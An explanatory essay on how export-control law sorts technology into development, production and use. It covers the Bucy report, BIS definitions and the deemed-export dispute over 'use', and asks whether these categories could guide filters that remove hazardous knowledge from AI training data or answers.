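# Development, production and use technology in export controls, and whether the distinction can guide AI hazard filters

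## How export controls came to cover knowledge as well as goods

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and information may leave a country, and who may receive them. They apply to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers or cultures of dangerous bacteria. They also cover "technology", which in export law means the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation. Sending a drawing of a machine abroad by e-mail can therefore need the same permission as shipping the machine.

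Export controls divide knowledge about goods by stage. Roughly, development is designing a thing, production is making it, and use is operating and maintaining it. Governments do not always control all three. AI developers face a similar problem when they decide which texts about a dangerous subject a model should learn from, and the export categories are one possible way to sort those texts.

### Licences, lists and codes

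An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods don't need one, and governments publish control lists to show exporters which ones do. The main American list for civilian and dual-use items is the Commerce Control List. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

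The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains, each category contains the same five groups, lettered A to E. Category 1, which takes in materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, has entries in all of them:

| Group | Contents | An entry in Category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Equipment, assemblies and components | 1A202: tubes of composite material, 75 to 400 mm across inside |
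| B | Test, inspection and production equipment | 1B001: machines for making or inspecting composites |
| C | Materials | 1C351: human and animal pathogens and toxins |
| D | Software | 1D390: software for controlling chemical production |
| E | Technology | 1E001: technology for developing or producing various listed items |

Each code is an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 1C351, the first digit gives the category and the letter gives the group. The number 351 falls in the range that BIS reserves for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and its last digit distinguishes neighbouring entries. The entry in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists the smallpox virus, the anthrax bacterium, ricin and about a hundred other agents.

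An exporter who finds an item there then checks the reasons for control. Most of these correspond to a column in a chart of countries, which shows whether exporting the item to its destination requires a licence. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS for one unless an exception covers the export.

Knowledge about the same pathogens has its own entries in group E. In the Federal Register, BIS describes one of them, 1E001, as covering technology for the "development" or "production" of the items concerned, and does not mention "use". Elsewhere the list gives the stages separate codes. For the composite tubes in 1A202, which BIS controls for nuclear reasons, technology for use falls under 1E201 and technology for development and production falls under 1E202.

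### Two informal arrangements and one body of law

Much of the American list comes from agreements among governments. One of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and had 42 members in March 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Its members agree on common lists, but each applies them through its own legislation and, in the arrangement's words, "on the basis of national discretion". No treaty binds them, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that the arrangement has no formal means of enforcing compliance.

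The Australia Group coordinates export controls related to chemical and biological weapons. In 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through legal trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but these differed, and buyers often got round them. Australia therefore brought the exporting countries together in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The group now has 43 participants: 42 countries and the European Union (NTI, *Australia Group (AG)*). All of them license exports of 89 chemical weapons precursors, and the group's *Activities* page also lists pathogens, dual-use equipment and "related technology" among the things they license. Participants "do not undertake any legally binding obligations", in the words of the group's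 *Introduction*.

The EAR is binding law for American exporters. When the Australia Group decided to control neosaxitoxin, a nerve poison, BIS added it to 1C351 by a rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS had earlier added Wassenaar's dual-use decisions to the EAR through the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018). Most military items fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations instead. The United States also adds items to its list on its own. The Australia Group has agreed to control everything in 1C351 except what is in paragraph b, as BIS noted in the Federal Register (2023), and that paragraph now contains only the Siberian subtype of tick-borne encephalitis virus.

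### The Bucy report

Before 1940 the United States had no legal means of stopping peacetime exports of militarily useful goods or information to a likely enemy. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 study, describes American firms selling almost anything to Germany, Italy and Japan until shortly before the war. A law of July 1940 then let the president curtail exports of munitions and of the machinery and supplies necessary for their "manufacture, servicing, or operation". This first statute therefore already referred to production and use, but only in connection with hardware.

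The Export Control Act of 1949 gave the executive broad power to license exports of technical data as well as products. That same year, the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body without a treaty, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. By the 1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

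During the détente after 1969, the allies approved the export of major car and semiconductor manufacturing facilities to the Soviet Union. Buying a factory, unlike buying its products, gives a country the ability to make those products itself. The Pentagon's research director asked the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, to study the export of technology, and the board assigned the study to a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments.

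The outcome was the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Four subcommittees had examined airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, and all concluded that controlling design and manufacturing know-how mattered most. They thought finished products needed control only where they had direct military significance.

They began by arguing that a buyer mostly gets what a product can do, since taking it apart rarely reveals how its maker currently designs and builds it. The valuable part is "the detail of how to do things". Engineers acquire this slowly and seldom give it away by accident, but a willing seller can teach it, and a country that has learnt it can then design the next product too. A seller can keep staff beside a large computer to watch what the customer does with it, and a government can refuse further supplies if the customer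 cheats, but neither measure can take back or control what the customer's engineers already know.

The task force supported this with a ranking of 17 ways technology moves between countries. Turnkey factories (plants that the seller hands over ready to run), licences that include extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked highest. Trade exhibits and commercial literature ranked lowest. Product sales also ranked low in all four industries, but the chart's entry covers only products sold without maintenance and operating data.

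That qualification matters for any attempt to separate making from operating. The task force named three kinds of export for the tightest control:

- arrays of design and manufacturing know-how;
- "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing, meaning the one special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line;
- products that come with sophisticated know-how for operating, applying or maintaining them.

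Operating knowledge is on the list because the manuals and maintenance procedures for complicated products, such as computers and jet engines, contain some of the design and manufacturing knowledge. The task force thought this less serious, since the knowledge they contain usually dates from when the product was designed. Even so, the task force, which did the most to rank design and manufacturing knowledge above operating knowledge, did not think the two could be cleanly separated.

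They also found that the sensitive stage varied by industry. It was manufacturing for semiconductors, and design and development for jet engines, where what users knew was already largely public.

The report is based on the considered opinion of people who knew their industries well, among them Gordon Moore of Intel, rather than on measurement. The agreement between four separate groups lends it some support, but the task force called its own ranking "obviously arbitrary". Many members came from companies that sold products abroad, and those companies stood to benefit from the recommendation to relax most product controls. The argument also assumes that the recipient is a state with a definite goal, competent specialists and an industrial base to support them. It does not cover someone who wants to cause harm once and has no interest in building an industry.

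### From the 1979 Act to Wassenaar

Three years later Bucy's priorities became law almost word for word. The *Export Administration Act of 1979* required the Secretary of Defense to list militarily critical technologies, with primary emphasis on the same three classes of export. The first version was due by October 1980, and the list was to become part of the commodity control list, the forerunner of today's control list. Like the task force, Congress distrusted safeguards. It told officials writing the regulations not to assume that anyone could devise effective ones to keep critical technology from being diverted to military use.

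Day-to-day practice changed less than the statute. The regulations that the National Academies described in 1987 used one definition of technical data to cover information for design, production, manufacture, "utilization" and reconstruction. Most technical data still left the country under general licences, which exporters could use without applying, although those for unpublished data mostly covered only non-communist destinations. Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in August 2018 (United States Code, *Export Administration*, 2020) and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act of that year.

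CoCom meanwhile lost its purpose. In 1991 its members agreed on a shorter "Core List". According to a White House statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1991), individual countries would go on controlling any dropped items that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members could veto one another's exports until January 1994, when exports were left to national discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, but its members agreed to keep applying its lists nationally until a successor was ready, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins. Twenty-eight countries settled the first elements of that successor in December 1995.

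The dual-use half of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (99) 1* (1999) opens with a General Technology Note, the rule that ties control of information to listed items. The note refers to technology "required" for the "development", "production" or "use" of those items. It lists these three stages as equals, whereas Bucy's task force had ranked them and included operating knowledge only when it came with a sophisticated product. Something like that ranking persists in individual entries, such as 1E001, that cover development and production but not use.

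The split also has a practical reason, which is that a customer who has lawfully bought a machine needs to know how to install, run and repair it. The rules let a minimum of such information be exported with the machine, which they could not do if they treated all knowledge about it alike.

### Exports that cross no border

Knowledge can reach foreign nationals without crossing a border, so the border is a poor place to control it. Bucy's task force already worried about students from communist countries training at American technical institutes. US law covers such cases with the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024)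 explain that this means the country where the person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. The employer or university needs a licence only if sending the same information to that country would need one. US permanent residents and certain protected persons, as defined in immigration law, are exempt. A conversation, a document, or a look at equipment that reveals how it works can count as a release. Most cases arise when a company hires a foreign engineer.

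### What a hazard filter is

A hazard filter is a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts text into classes) that removes dangerous knowledge from an AI model's training data or blocks it in the model's answers. To filter training data, the developer runs the filter over the text before training and discards the documents it flags, so the model never learns from them. When the filter is applied to answers instead, the model may well contain the dangerous knowledge. The filter checks users' requests, the model's answers, or both, and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A developer can loosen a filter on answers for a hospital or a government laboratory, whereas restoring discarded documents requires training the model again.

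Subject matter alone is a crude test of what counts as dangerous. A filter that discards everything about anthrax also discards what a doctor needs to recognise an infection and what a clean-up crew needs to make a building safe. Export controls handle a similar problem item by item. Entry 1C351 excludes all vaccines and certain diagnostic kits, which have a separate code, 1C991.

A distinction between making and operating could apply more generally. Defenders spend much of their time operating detectors, protective suits, decontamination equipment and the like, and most never need to produce the agent they are defending against. If the dangerous knowledge lay mainly in design and production, a developer could discard texts on those subjects and keep the rest, without having to foresee each defensive use. Some forty governments already sort technical information this way, so the developer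 would not have to invent the categories.

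## What counts as development, production and use

Control lists use the words development, production and use in both an ordinary and a defined sense. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), a term in double quotation marks has the meaning given in the list's own glossary, and the same term without the marks has its dictionary meaning. The glossary entries for the three stages are short:

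| Stage | Extent | Activities named |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Everything before serial production | Design, including its research, analyses, concepts and data; assembling and testing prototypes; pilot production; turning design data into a product; configuration, integration and layouts |
| Production | All stages of production | Product engineering, manufacture, integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance |
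| Use | Only the activities named | Operation, installation (including on site), maintenance in the sense of checking, repair, overhaul and refurbishing |

The American definitions, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Definitions of Terms* as of August 2026, match these word for word. The Australia Group divides technology into the same three stages, in very similar wording. BIS applies one set of definitions across all ten categories of its control list, so the same words must cover jet engines, lasers and anthrax cultures.

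Governments adopt new editions of the lists at different speeds. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page has the edition members agreed in December 2025. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), published a month earlier, follows the December 2024 edition, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The delay probably makes little difference to the definitions of development, production and use. BIS did not change them in 2016, when it rewrote many of the surrounding terms, and ten years later the three definitions still matched Wassenaar's 2022 text.

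The definition of technology itself varies more. Wassenaar's definition covers "specific information", including training, working knowledge and consulting as well as documents. BIS drops the word "specific". After development, production and use, it lists the six activities of use separately and adds any other activity named in a control list entry. Information that is not necessary for any of these does not count as technology, and BIS added a note in 2016 to clarify that its regulations do not cover it.

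The definitions of development and production both introduce their activities with "such as", and Wassenaar's members have agreed that lists introduced this way are only illustrations. Design work that the list doesn't name is therefore still development if it comes before serial production. The definition of use has no "such as", so its six activities appear to be a complete list. Anything else people do with a finished item, such as disposing of it, falls outside unless a particular entry names it.

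### Where the stages overlap

Development ends when serial production begins, and its definition includes pilot production, a trial run before regular manufacture. Workers on a pilot line make real units, but the information they need counts as development technology. Product engineering, which adapts a design so that a factory can make it, counts as production, although the engineers doing it are still designing.

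Development includes assembling and testing prototypes, and production includes assembling and testing finished units. The procedure may be identical, since a vibration test for a pump is much the same for the first pump as for the five-hundredth. A document describing that test may not show which stage it belongs to, so a reader would have to know whether the pump was already in production.

A laboratory may build one instrument, or make one batch of a chemical, and never begin serial production. Read literally, the definition of development covers all of this work because it came before serial production, but the definition of production includes "manufacture". Exporters often don't have to decide which definition applies, because entries such as 1E001 control development and production together. Anyone who wanted to treat design texts and manufacturing texts differently would have to decide.

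The lists do not separate development and production consistently. BIS uses the term "build-to-print technology" for production information that lets a capable manufacturer make or repair a part from drawings without further help and without learning how the designers arrived at it. Information that reveals development technology does not qualify. But BIS's examples of development technology include "detailed process or manufacturing know-how", which most people would consider production. The entry on production equipment in Wassenaar's Munitions List has its own definition of 'production', which includes design. BIS also defines "production equipment" to include equipment for development in entries that derive from the Missile Technology Control Regime, another informal arrangement among governments.

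Production also overlaps with use. Under the build-to-print definition, the same drawings can be used to make a part or to repair one, and overhaul can require more than drawings. Mechanics overhaul a jet engine by taking it apart and restoring its worn parts, and for some parts they need to know how the maker cast, coated or machined them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement dealt with this in a statement on gas turbine engines. Controlled development or production technology for these engines remains controlled when someone uses it for repair, rebuilding or overhaul. The statement exempts documents for calibrating, removing or replacing damaged "line replaceable units", which are modules that mechanics swap as a whole, and documents for replacing an entire engine. Instructions for replacing a module are therefore uncontrolled, but instructions for rebuilding it are controlled if they contain the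 maker's production technology. An airline might keep both in one maintenance library and describe all of it as maintenance.

A more basic overlap arises because each definition refers to a particular item. Wassenaar lists both composite structures and the machines that wind fibre into them. Instructions for running a winding machine are use technology for the machine and may also be production technology for the composite. A reader has to decide which item the information is about before choosing a label, and with production equipment there are always at least two possibilities, the equipment and what it makes.

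The Munitions List separately covers the technology required to design, assemble, operate, maintain and repair complete production plants for listed weapons, even if none of the plant's components is listed. An exporter therefore cannot argue that running the plant is merely the use of ordinary machines. A hazard filter would need a similar rule, because making a chemical or biological agent consists largely of operating equipment.

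### Changing a design

An owner who changes a machine's design, rather than running or repairing it, is again engaged in development or production. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this rule to its definition of technology in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Companies, which usually make several versions of a product, had struggled to classify both the information the versions shared and the information they did not.

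BIS's first draft, from June 2015, said that modifying an existing item creates a new item, and that technology for the modification is for the "development" of the new item. Two commenters found this overbroad or confusing, and one asked BIS to add production. The final note covers only changes to an item's design, beginning "The modification of the design of an existing item creates a new item". It also adds production, so technology for the modified design counts as technology for developing or producing the new item.

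The words "of the design", which were not in the draft, separate repairing a machine from creating a new item. A mechanic who replaces a worn bearing with an identical one has changed the machine but not its design, and is still repairing it. Under this wording, an engineer who designs a different bearing so that the machine can run faster has created a new item.

BIS illustrated the note with the example of a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft. The switch falls under 9A991.d, an aerospace entry whose items the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Technology for the switch falls under 9E991, the corresponding entry in the technology group.

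The company later modifies the switch to work in a military aircraft, and BIS calls the result the "dash one" model. In the example, this model is specially designed for a military aircraft, so it falls under 9A610.x, a catch-all for military aircraft parts and accessories. The 6 in the number marks it as part of the "600 series", munitions entries that cover many items formerly on the State Department's list. The corresponding technology entry is 9E610.

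The company now has a civil switch and a military one. Information common to both stays under 9E991, even though nobody could build the military switch without it. Only the additional or different information required to turn the civil switch into the military one falls under 9E610.

Suppose the military aircraft vibrates more, so its switch has a stiffer housing. The contacts are the same in both switches, so their drawings stay under 9E991 and could go to a foreign supplier on the terms for civil aircraft parts. The drawings for the stiffer housing fall under 9E610, so sending them abroad would be subject to the rules for munitions entries.

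BIS therefore classifies the information by comparing the product with a less controlled one and asking what had to change. This only works if a less controlled product exists and somebody knows what the two have in common. The company that makes both switches can compare its own drawings, but an outsider who found one unlabelled drawing of a switch would have trouble telling whether it belonged under 9E991 or 9E610. The "required" test, which concerns how closely information must be tied to a controlled item, is based on the same kind of difference.

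Under Wassenaar's General Technology Note, technology required for a listed item remains controlled even if it can also be used for an unlisted one. For example, a controlled process stays controlled when a company uses it to make something harmless.

Under BIS's definition of "specially designed", an exporter may need to know whether a product is in production or still in development. Work that only makes the product cheaper, more reliable or easier to maintain leaves it in production. A new version that changes its basic performance or capability is in development until that version enters production. The modification note has no such threshold, so even a small design change is enough to create a new item. The two rules are compatible because the first concerns the stage a product has reached and the second concerns how to classify information. For example, an engineer who redesigns a seal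 so that it lasts longer has created a new item under BIS's definitions, but the product is still in production.

### Manuals that travel with the machine

The General Technology Note allows a machine to be exported with the information needed to run it. It exempts from control the minimum technology needed to install, operate, check or repair an item, provided that the item is not controlled or that a government has authorised its export. Global Affairs Canada's guide to Canadian export controls, which incorporates the Wassenaar list of December 2023, repeats this exemption, and the Munitions List has an equivalent for weapons.

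The release covers less than the definition of use does. It leaves out overhaul and refurbishing, the activities most likely to require the maker's own knowledge. The word "minimum" limits the release further. Wassenaar's glossary does not define that word, so it has its dictionary meaning, and the exporter has to judge how much the customer needs. A repair probably requires a table of bolt torques but not an explanation of how the designers calculated them.

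Four entries are exceptions to the release, two in the materials category (1.E.2.e and 1.E.2.f) and two in the marine category (8.E.2.a and 8.E.2.b). Technology in these entries stays under control even when it is the minimum that a lawful customer needs. In a few cases, then, governments evidently consider the knowledge of how to install, run or repair something sensitive in its own right, so even the most basic operating knowledge is not automatically safe to release.

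The release also depends on facts outside the manual's text. The same page can be free of control when it accompanies a licensed machine but need a licence when the customer obtained the machine some other way. An AI developer sorting training documents has no shipment to refer to. It could borrow the idea of a necessary minimum, but it would have to decide for itself which items people may lawfully own and operate.

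### Entries that name single activities

Many entries do not follow the three stages. Under a note to BIS's definition of use, an entry that names one or more of the six activities covers only those, so an entry for installation technology does not cover repair. An entry for "use" technology is harder to interpret, because exporters and governments have disagreed about whether the word means all six activities together or any one of them.

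During the 2016 revision, three commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to stop listing the six activities separately in its definition of technology, or to limit the separate listing to the 600 series. The agency refused, saying that entries outside the 600 series may also name the activities individually. It also refused another commenter's request to drop installation, saying that many entries explicitly control installation technology.

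Wassenaar's Munitions List omits the defined term "use". Its technology entry instead lists development, production and each of the six activities in the definition of "use", joined by "or". It also includes activities outside the standard definitions. One provision covers technology required exclusively for incorporating certain "biocatalysts" into military materials. These are enzymes and other biological compounds that break down chemical warfare agents, so the provision controls knowledge useful mainly for protection and clean-up.

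The Munitions List's entry on software covers software for the development, production, operation or maintenance of equipment, but only for the development or production of materials. This is sensible, since people do not install or overhaul a material. For the same reason, the definition of use, which seems written for machines, fits a chemical or a bacterial culture poorly. Releasing a poison gas is "use" in the everyday sense, but it is not obviously operation, and it is certainly not installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing.

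In a statement attached to the General Technology Note, Wassenaar's members agree to treat transfers of technology for "production" or "development" with vigilance, but they do not mention use. Bucy's task force had also ranked those two stages highest.

### Stages and purposes

All these categories describe an item's stage, whether design, manufacture or use, and do not depend on why somebody wants the information. Wassenaar's dual-use list includes gas masks, protective suits and detectors for chemical agents. Designing a gas mask is development, just as designing a guidance system is, and running a detector is operation, just as running a machine that makes missile parts is. A defender who needs to build a better mask filter needs development and production technology, while an attacker who has bought a sprayer may need only the operating manual.

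Under export law, officials consider purpose at a different point, when an exporter applies for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security and the other reviewing agencies know the named recipient and stated purpose when they decide. Their approval covers the end use described in the application, and a different end use in the same country may need a new authorisation. Whether the information is for development, production or use only helps determine whether the exporter needed to apply.

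## Whether "use" means all six activities or any one of them

The American definition of "use" lists operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. This could mean that information must cover all six activities to count as use technology, or that covering any one of them is enough. An operating manual alone would count only under the second reading. Senior BIS officials agreed to that reading in 2004, but in 2006 BIS decided that all six were necessary.

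### The 2004 inspection

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) reported that some senior licensing officials at BIS took the "and" in the definition of "use" to mean all six activities. The report was one of a series of yearly reviews of export controls ordered by Congress. The inspectors disagreed with the officials. They argued that an ordinary export licence covers all six activities because a foreign buyer needs to do everything with the machine, but a single student or employee in the United States would rarely have the skill or the responsibility for all of them. They thought the officials' reading made the aim of controlling this technology "almost unobtainable".

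BIS could not produce any documents showing where the definition came from or what its drafters intended. The inspectors therefore compared how four international arrangements listed the activities. Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group used "and", as the American definition did. The Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime used either "or" or no conjunction. The Defense Department office that helps review licence applications read the American definition as if it had "and/or" between all the activities. When the inspectors presented their findings, senior BIS officials agreed that the definition should be read that way.

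One of the inspectors' examples came from the Commerce Department's own National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its machine shop in Maryland had a computer-controlled cutting machine called a five-axis machine tool. Machine tools have many civilian uses, but they can also make missile parts and centrifuges for enriching uranium. BIS controlled NIST's machine under 2B001 and the technology for its use under 2E201. Only two NIST employees, both US citizens, had the passwords to run it. But the laboratory hosted about 45 foreign guest researchers at a time, and the shop was open to all of them during working hours. The inspectors saw the operating manual on a tool cabinet there.

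NIST replied that, under BIS's definition, no foreign national from a country of concern had ever "used" the machine. The inspectors answered that a researcher could receive the technology without touching the machine, for instance by reading the manual. They were right that the rule concerns information, but this weakens their own argument that nobody does all six jobs, because someone who reads a complete set of service manuals may learn about all six activities without doing any of them. The amount of technology that escapes control under the all-six reading therefore depends on what the documents contain as well as on how employers divide the work.

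### What the universities and companies said

American export controls largely exempt the results of research intended for publication. Some universities assumed that this exemption also covered the equipment their researchers used, but BIS told the inspectors that it did not. This mattered little while "use" technology had to cover all six activities, because few students learn to overhaul a laboratory instrument. If the definition said "or" instead of "and", a university might need a licence whenever somebody taught a foreign student to operate a controlled instrument.

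The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of 160 research universities, hospitals and institutes, set out the universities' "grave concern" in its July 2004 *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report*.

The following March, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on the inspectors' wording in *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2005). The wording covered "all aspects of 'use,' such as" the six activities, now joined by "or". The words "such as" would also have made the six activities examples, so other ways of using a machine could count too.

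BIS received 311 comments. The senders included 88 academic institutions, 20 academic associations, 22 companies and 25 trade associations, and most of those who discussed the definition opposed changing it. COGR's president, Katharina Phillips (2005), in *Comment letter on Department of Commerce recommendations on deemed export controls*, gave estimates from its members:

- Some universities thought that close to 6,000 people on a single campus could need licences, about six times as many as BIS then handled in a year for the whole country.
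- One university had more than 50,000 pieces of equipment that had cost over $5,000 each, and staff would have to check every one.
- A contractor asked $1.5 million just to survey one university's equipment and list the items with controlled use technology.
- Several universities expected to spend as much as $5 million each on classifying equipment and applying for licences, and up to $1 million a year after that.
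- Universities with a lot of equipment expected the work to take 40,000 to 60,000 hours.

These figures come from institutions that wanted the proposal to fail, so they are probably near the upper end of what it would have cost. The 6,000 figure seems to assume that any foreign student or researcher might come across any controlled machine, so a university would have to apply for licences to cover them all. Phillips acknowledged that COGR's members could not estimate the number of licences with any precision. She also wrote that university researchers may engage in all six activities. If so, universities already had some reason to find out which of their machines were controlled, and the change to "or" would not have caused the whole cost of the survey.

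Some companies expected the change to make little difference because many firms already read the definition as if it said "or". Firms and universities had therefore been applying the same definition differently.

Phillips also suggested ways to avoid the choice. BIS could create a licence exception for basic operation, maintenance and training. Or, for university research, it could control only information that is not generally available in the United States, such as blueprints or source code shared under a non-disclosure agreement. Many advanced instruments come with proprietary manuals, which do not count as published information even though anyone who buys the instrument gets one. Under her second proposal, whether a manual was controlled would depend on how freely people could obtain it, not on how many of the six activities it covered.

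### BIS keeps "and"

BIS withdrew the proposal in the Federal Register (2006) on 31 May and announced that information must cover all six activities to count as use technology. It gave two main reasons. If the definition used "or", merely operating a controlled item could require a licence, and BIS expected many more applications without a corresponding gain in security. BIS also argued that only the six activities together would teach a foreign national enough to copy the item or improve its performance.

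BIS traced this second reason to CoCom, whose members had worried that communist countries would reverse-engineer Western equipment. Wassenaar then adopted the definition unchanged. The explanation is plausible and fits the Bucy task force's concern about maintenance manuals. But the notice cites no CoCom document, and BIS had found none for the inspectors in 2004.

Even if the history is right, it justifies the policy only where the danger is that someone will copy the equipment. A country that wants to build its own machine tools needs to know how an existing one was made, but someone who already has a machine and wants to cut centrifuge parts on it needs to know how to run it.

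Information about some of the six activities also reveals more than information about others. Instructions for overhauling a machine probably disclose more of its design than instructions for switching it on, yet overhaul and operation each count as one activity. If a company teaches a foreign engineer everything except installation, the information is not use technology under BIS's policy, although the engineer may have learnt nearly everything about the machine. Some of that information may still be controlled as production technology.

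BIS called its reading a "bright line rule", and it is clearer than leaving each exporter to decide whether "and" or "or" joins the six activities. But an exporter still has to decide whether a set of documents covers, for example, both overhaul and refurbishing, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

### One student under both readings

Suppose a university owns a machine tool like NIST's, and a doctoral student comes from a country to which exports of the machine's use technology need a licence. The manual is proprietary, so it is not published information. A technician teaches the student to clamp a piece of metal in place, load a program, and start and stop the machine. The manufacturer's engineers do all the installation, repair and overhaul, and do not share their instructions. Assume that everything the technician explains is tied closely enough to the machine's controlled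 features that 2E201 covers it if it counts as use technology.

| Information the student receives | If all six activities are necessary | If any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| How to operate the machine | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| How to operate it and carry out routine checks | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Complete documentation for all six activities | Licence needed | Licence needed |
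| Three activities, while a second student from the same country learns the other three | No licence needed for either | Licence needed for both |

In the first row, the student, machine and lesson are the same under both readings, which differ only in whether "and" or "or" joins the six activities. Most people who work with a machine learn to run it and perhaps to look after it, but very few learn to rebuild it. Where an entry relies on the word "use", most operating knowledge is therefore controlled under the "or" reading but not under the "and" reading.

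The last row is an objection to the all-six policy from the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007). The Commerce Department had set up the committee after receiving the many comments, and Norman Augustine, the former head of Lockheed Martin, chaired it. The committee pointed out that two people acting together could each learn three of the activities and so gain full knowledge of the machine without either needing a licence. It also noted that work supporting almost all recent university research had escaped licensing, largely because of the "and".

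Even so, the committee did not recommend "or". It wanted to replace the whole licensing process with seven questions, including where the person's loyalties lay, whether the knowledge had a truly significant military application, and whether people could readily get it outside the United States. Nobody would have to distinguish operating knowledge from manufacturing knowledge or research results, so the argument over "and" would no longer matter. If the government rejected this plan, the committee advised keeping "and", which was at least "reasonably widely understood" and helped American research.

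The committee therefore thought that, for deemed exports, the government should sort knowledge by its consequences rather than by stage. In February 2008 BIS announced that it had finished reviewing the recommendations and was consulting other agencies (Physics Today, *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*). That month, in a letter published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2008), twelve business organisations questioned whether the recommendations were practical and warned that they could harm America's technological lead. BIS continued to require all six activities for "use".

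### How well each reading holds up

The argument for reading "use" as any one of the six activities is that requiring all six leaves too much uncontrolled. Operating a machine is the most obvious way to use it, and a control that does not cover operation would not stop someone who wants what the machine can make. Critics replied that the inspectors had not found any case in which controlled use technology had illegally reached a foreign national. But under the all-six reading, teaching a foreign student to operate a controlled machine is usually legal, so a search for violations would not find it. The inspectors also did not show that such lessons had caused any harm.

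The argument for "and" is that "or" covers too much. The committee's figures on deemed export licences partly support this. From 2002 to 2007 BIS received between about 700 and 1,060 applications a year, approved 84 to 92 per cent, and rejected less than 1 per cent. It returned most of the others because they were incomplete or no licence was needed. If BIS had decided university applications at similar rates, "or" would have led to thousands more applications and very few refusals.

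That comparison has limits because most approvals come with conditions on what the person may learn, so even an approved licence can restrict them. The existing applicants were also unusual, because three companies had submitted 54 per cent of the recent applications, mostly for work in telecommunications, electronics and computing. Students in a biology or engineering laboratory might raise other concerns.

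On balance, defining "use" as any one of the six activities looks unworkable as a rule for every controlled machine on an open campus. Requiring all six is more practical, but it leaves knowledge of simple operation almost entirely uncontrolled, even for machines where operation is the main danger. Neither reading suits the whole control list, because the danger of knowing how to operate an item varies so much from one item to another.

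### Entries that list the activities separately

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can deal with this variation by naming the activities individually in an entry instead of writing "use", whether in the 600 series of military items or elsewhere on the list. In its 2016 revision of the regulations, BIS kept its policy that "use" means all six activities, but explained that entries that name the activities individually often join them with "or".

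If an entry covers technology for the "operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, or refurbishing" of an item, lessons in operation alone are enough for the entry to apply, even though BIS still reads "use" as all six activities together. If the student in the example were learning to run an instrument covered by such an entry, the technician's lesson could need a licence.

An entry that says "use" controls less than one that lists the activities that make up use, which is confusing at first. But this lets BIS leave operating knowledge uncontrolled for most equipment and control it where the danger seems greater. Exporters have to read the particular entry, because the general definition does not settle what that entry controls.

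Someone who reads only the definition could still make the inspectors' argument. During the 2016 revision, one commenter asked BIS to add a note stating that all six activities are necessary. BIS declined because the definition already joins them with "and", and said it would make the point in an FAQ instead. The law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *Get Ready* (2016) that the new rule "codifies" the all-six policy. That goes too far, because BIS restated the policy in the explanation it published with the rule but did not change the definition.

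The difference could matter in a dispute. In the same rulemaking, thirty commenters objected to BIS moving an older set of questions and answers from the regulations to its website, arguing in part that guidance on a website carries less weight.

### Other governments

It is unclear whether other governments also require all six activities. The wording of the international lists is not consistent enough to show this, since the inspectors found in 2004 that only two of the four arrangements joined the activities with "and". American officials have had to apply a definition to the Australia Group's items that differed from the group's own. These items include fermenters that hold 20 litres or more, and two of the nine universities the inspectors visited had models more than ten times that size.

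Governments that use Wassenaar's definition, which joins the six activities with "and", could still disagree about whether "use" means all six or any one, as the Commerce and Defense Departments did. Other countries may also have had less reason to settle the question. In 2007, according to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, the United States was the only member of these arrangements that licensed deemed exports. The others relied largely on visas, intelligence and commercial protections for intellectual property. Teaching a foreign student to run a machine in one of their laboratories would therefore not have raised the question, although e-mailing the same instructions abroad might have.

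An AI developer who borrowed the "use" category for a hazard filter would also have to choose a reading. If "use" meant any one of the six activities, the filter would remove ordinary operating manuals for every machine on its list. If it meant all six together, the filter would remove only documents that cover all of them and would keep separate manuals for operation, repair and overhaul. A model trained on those separate manuals could learn everything the committee's two students knew between them.

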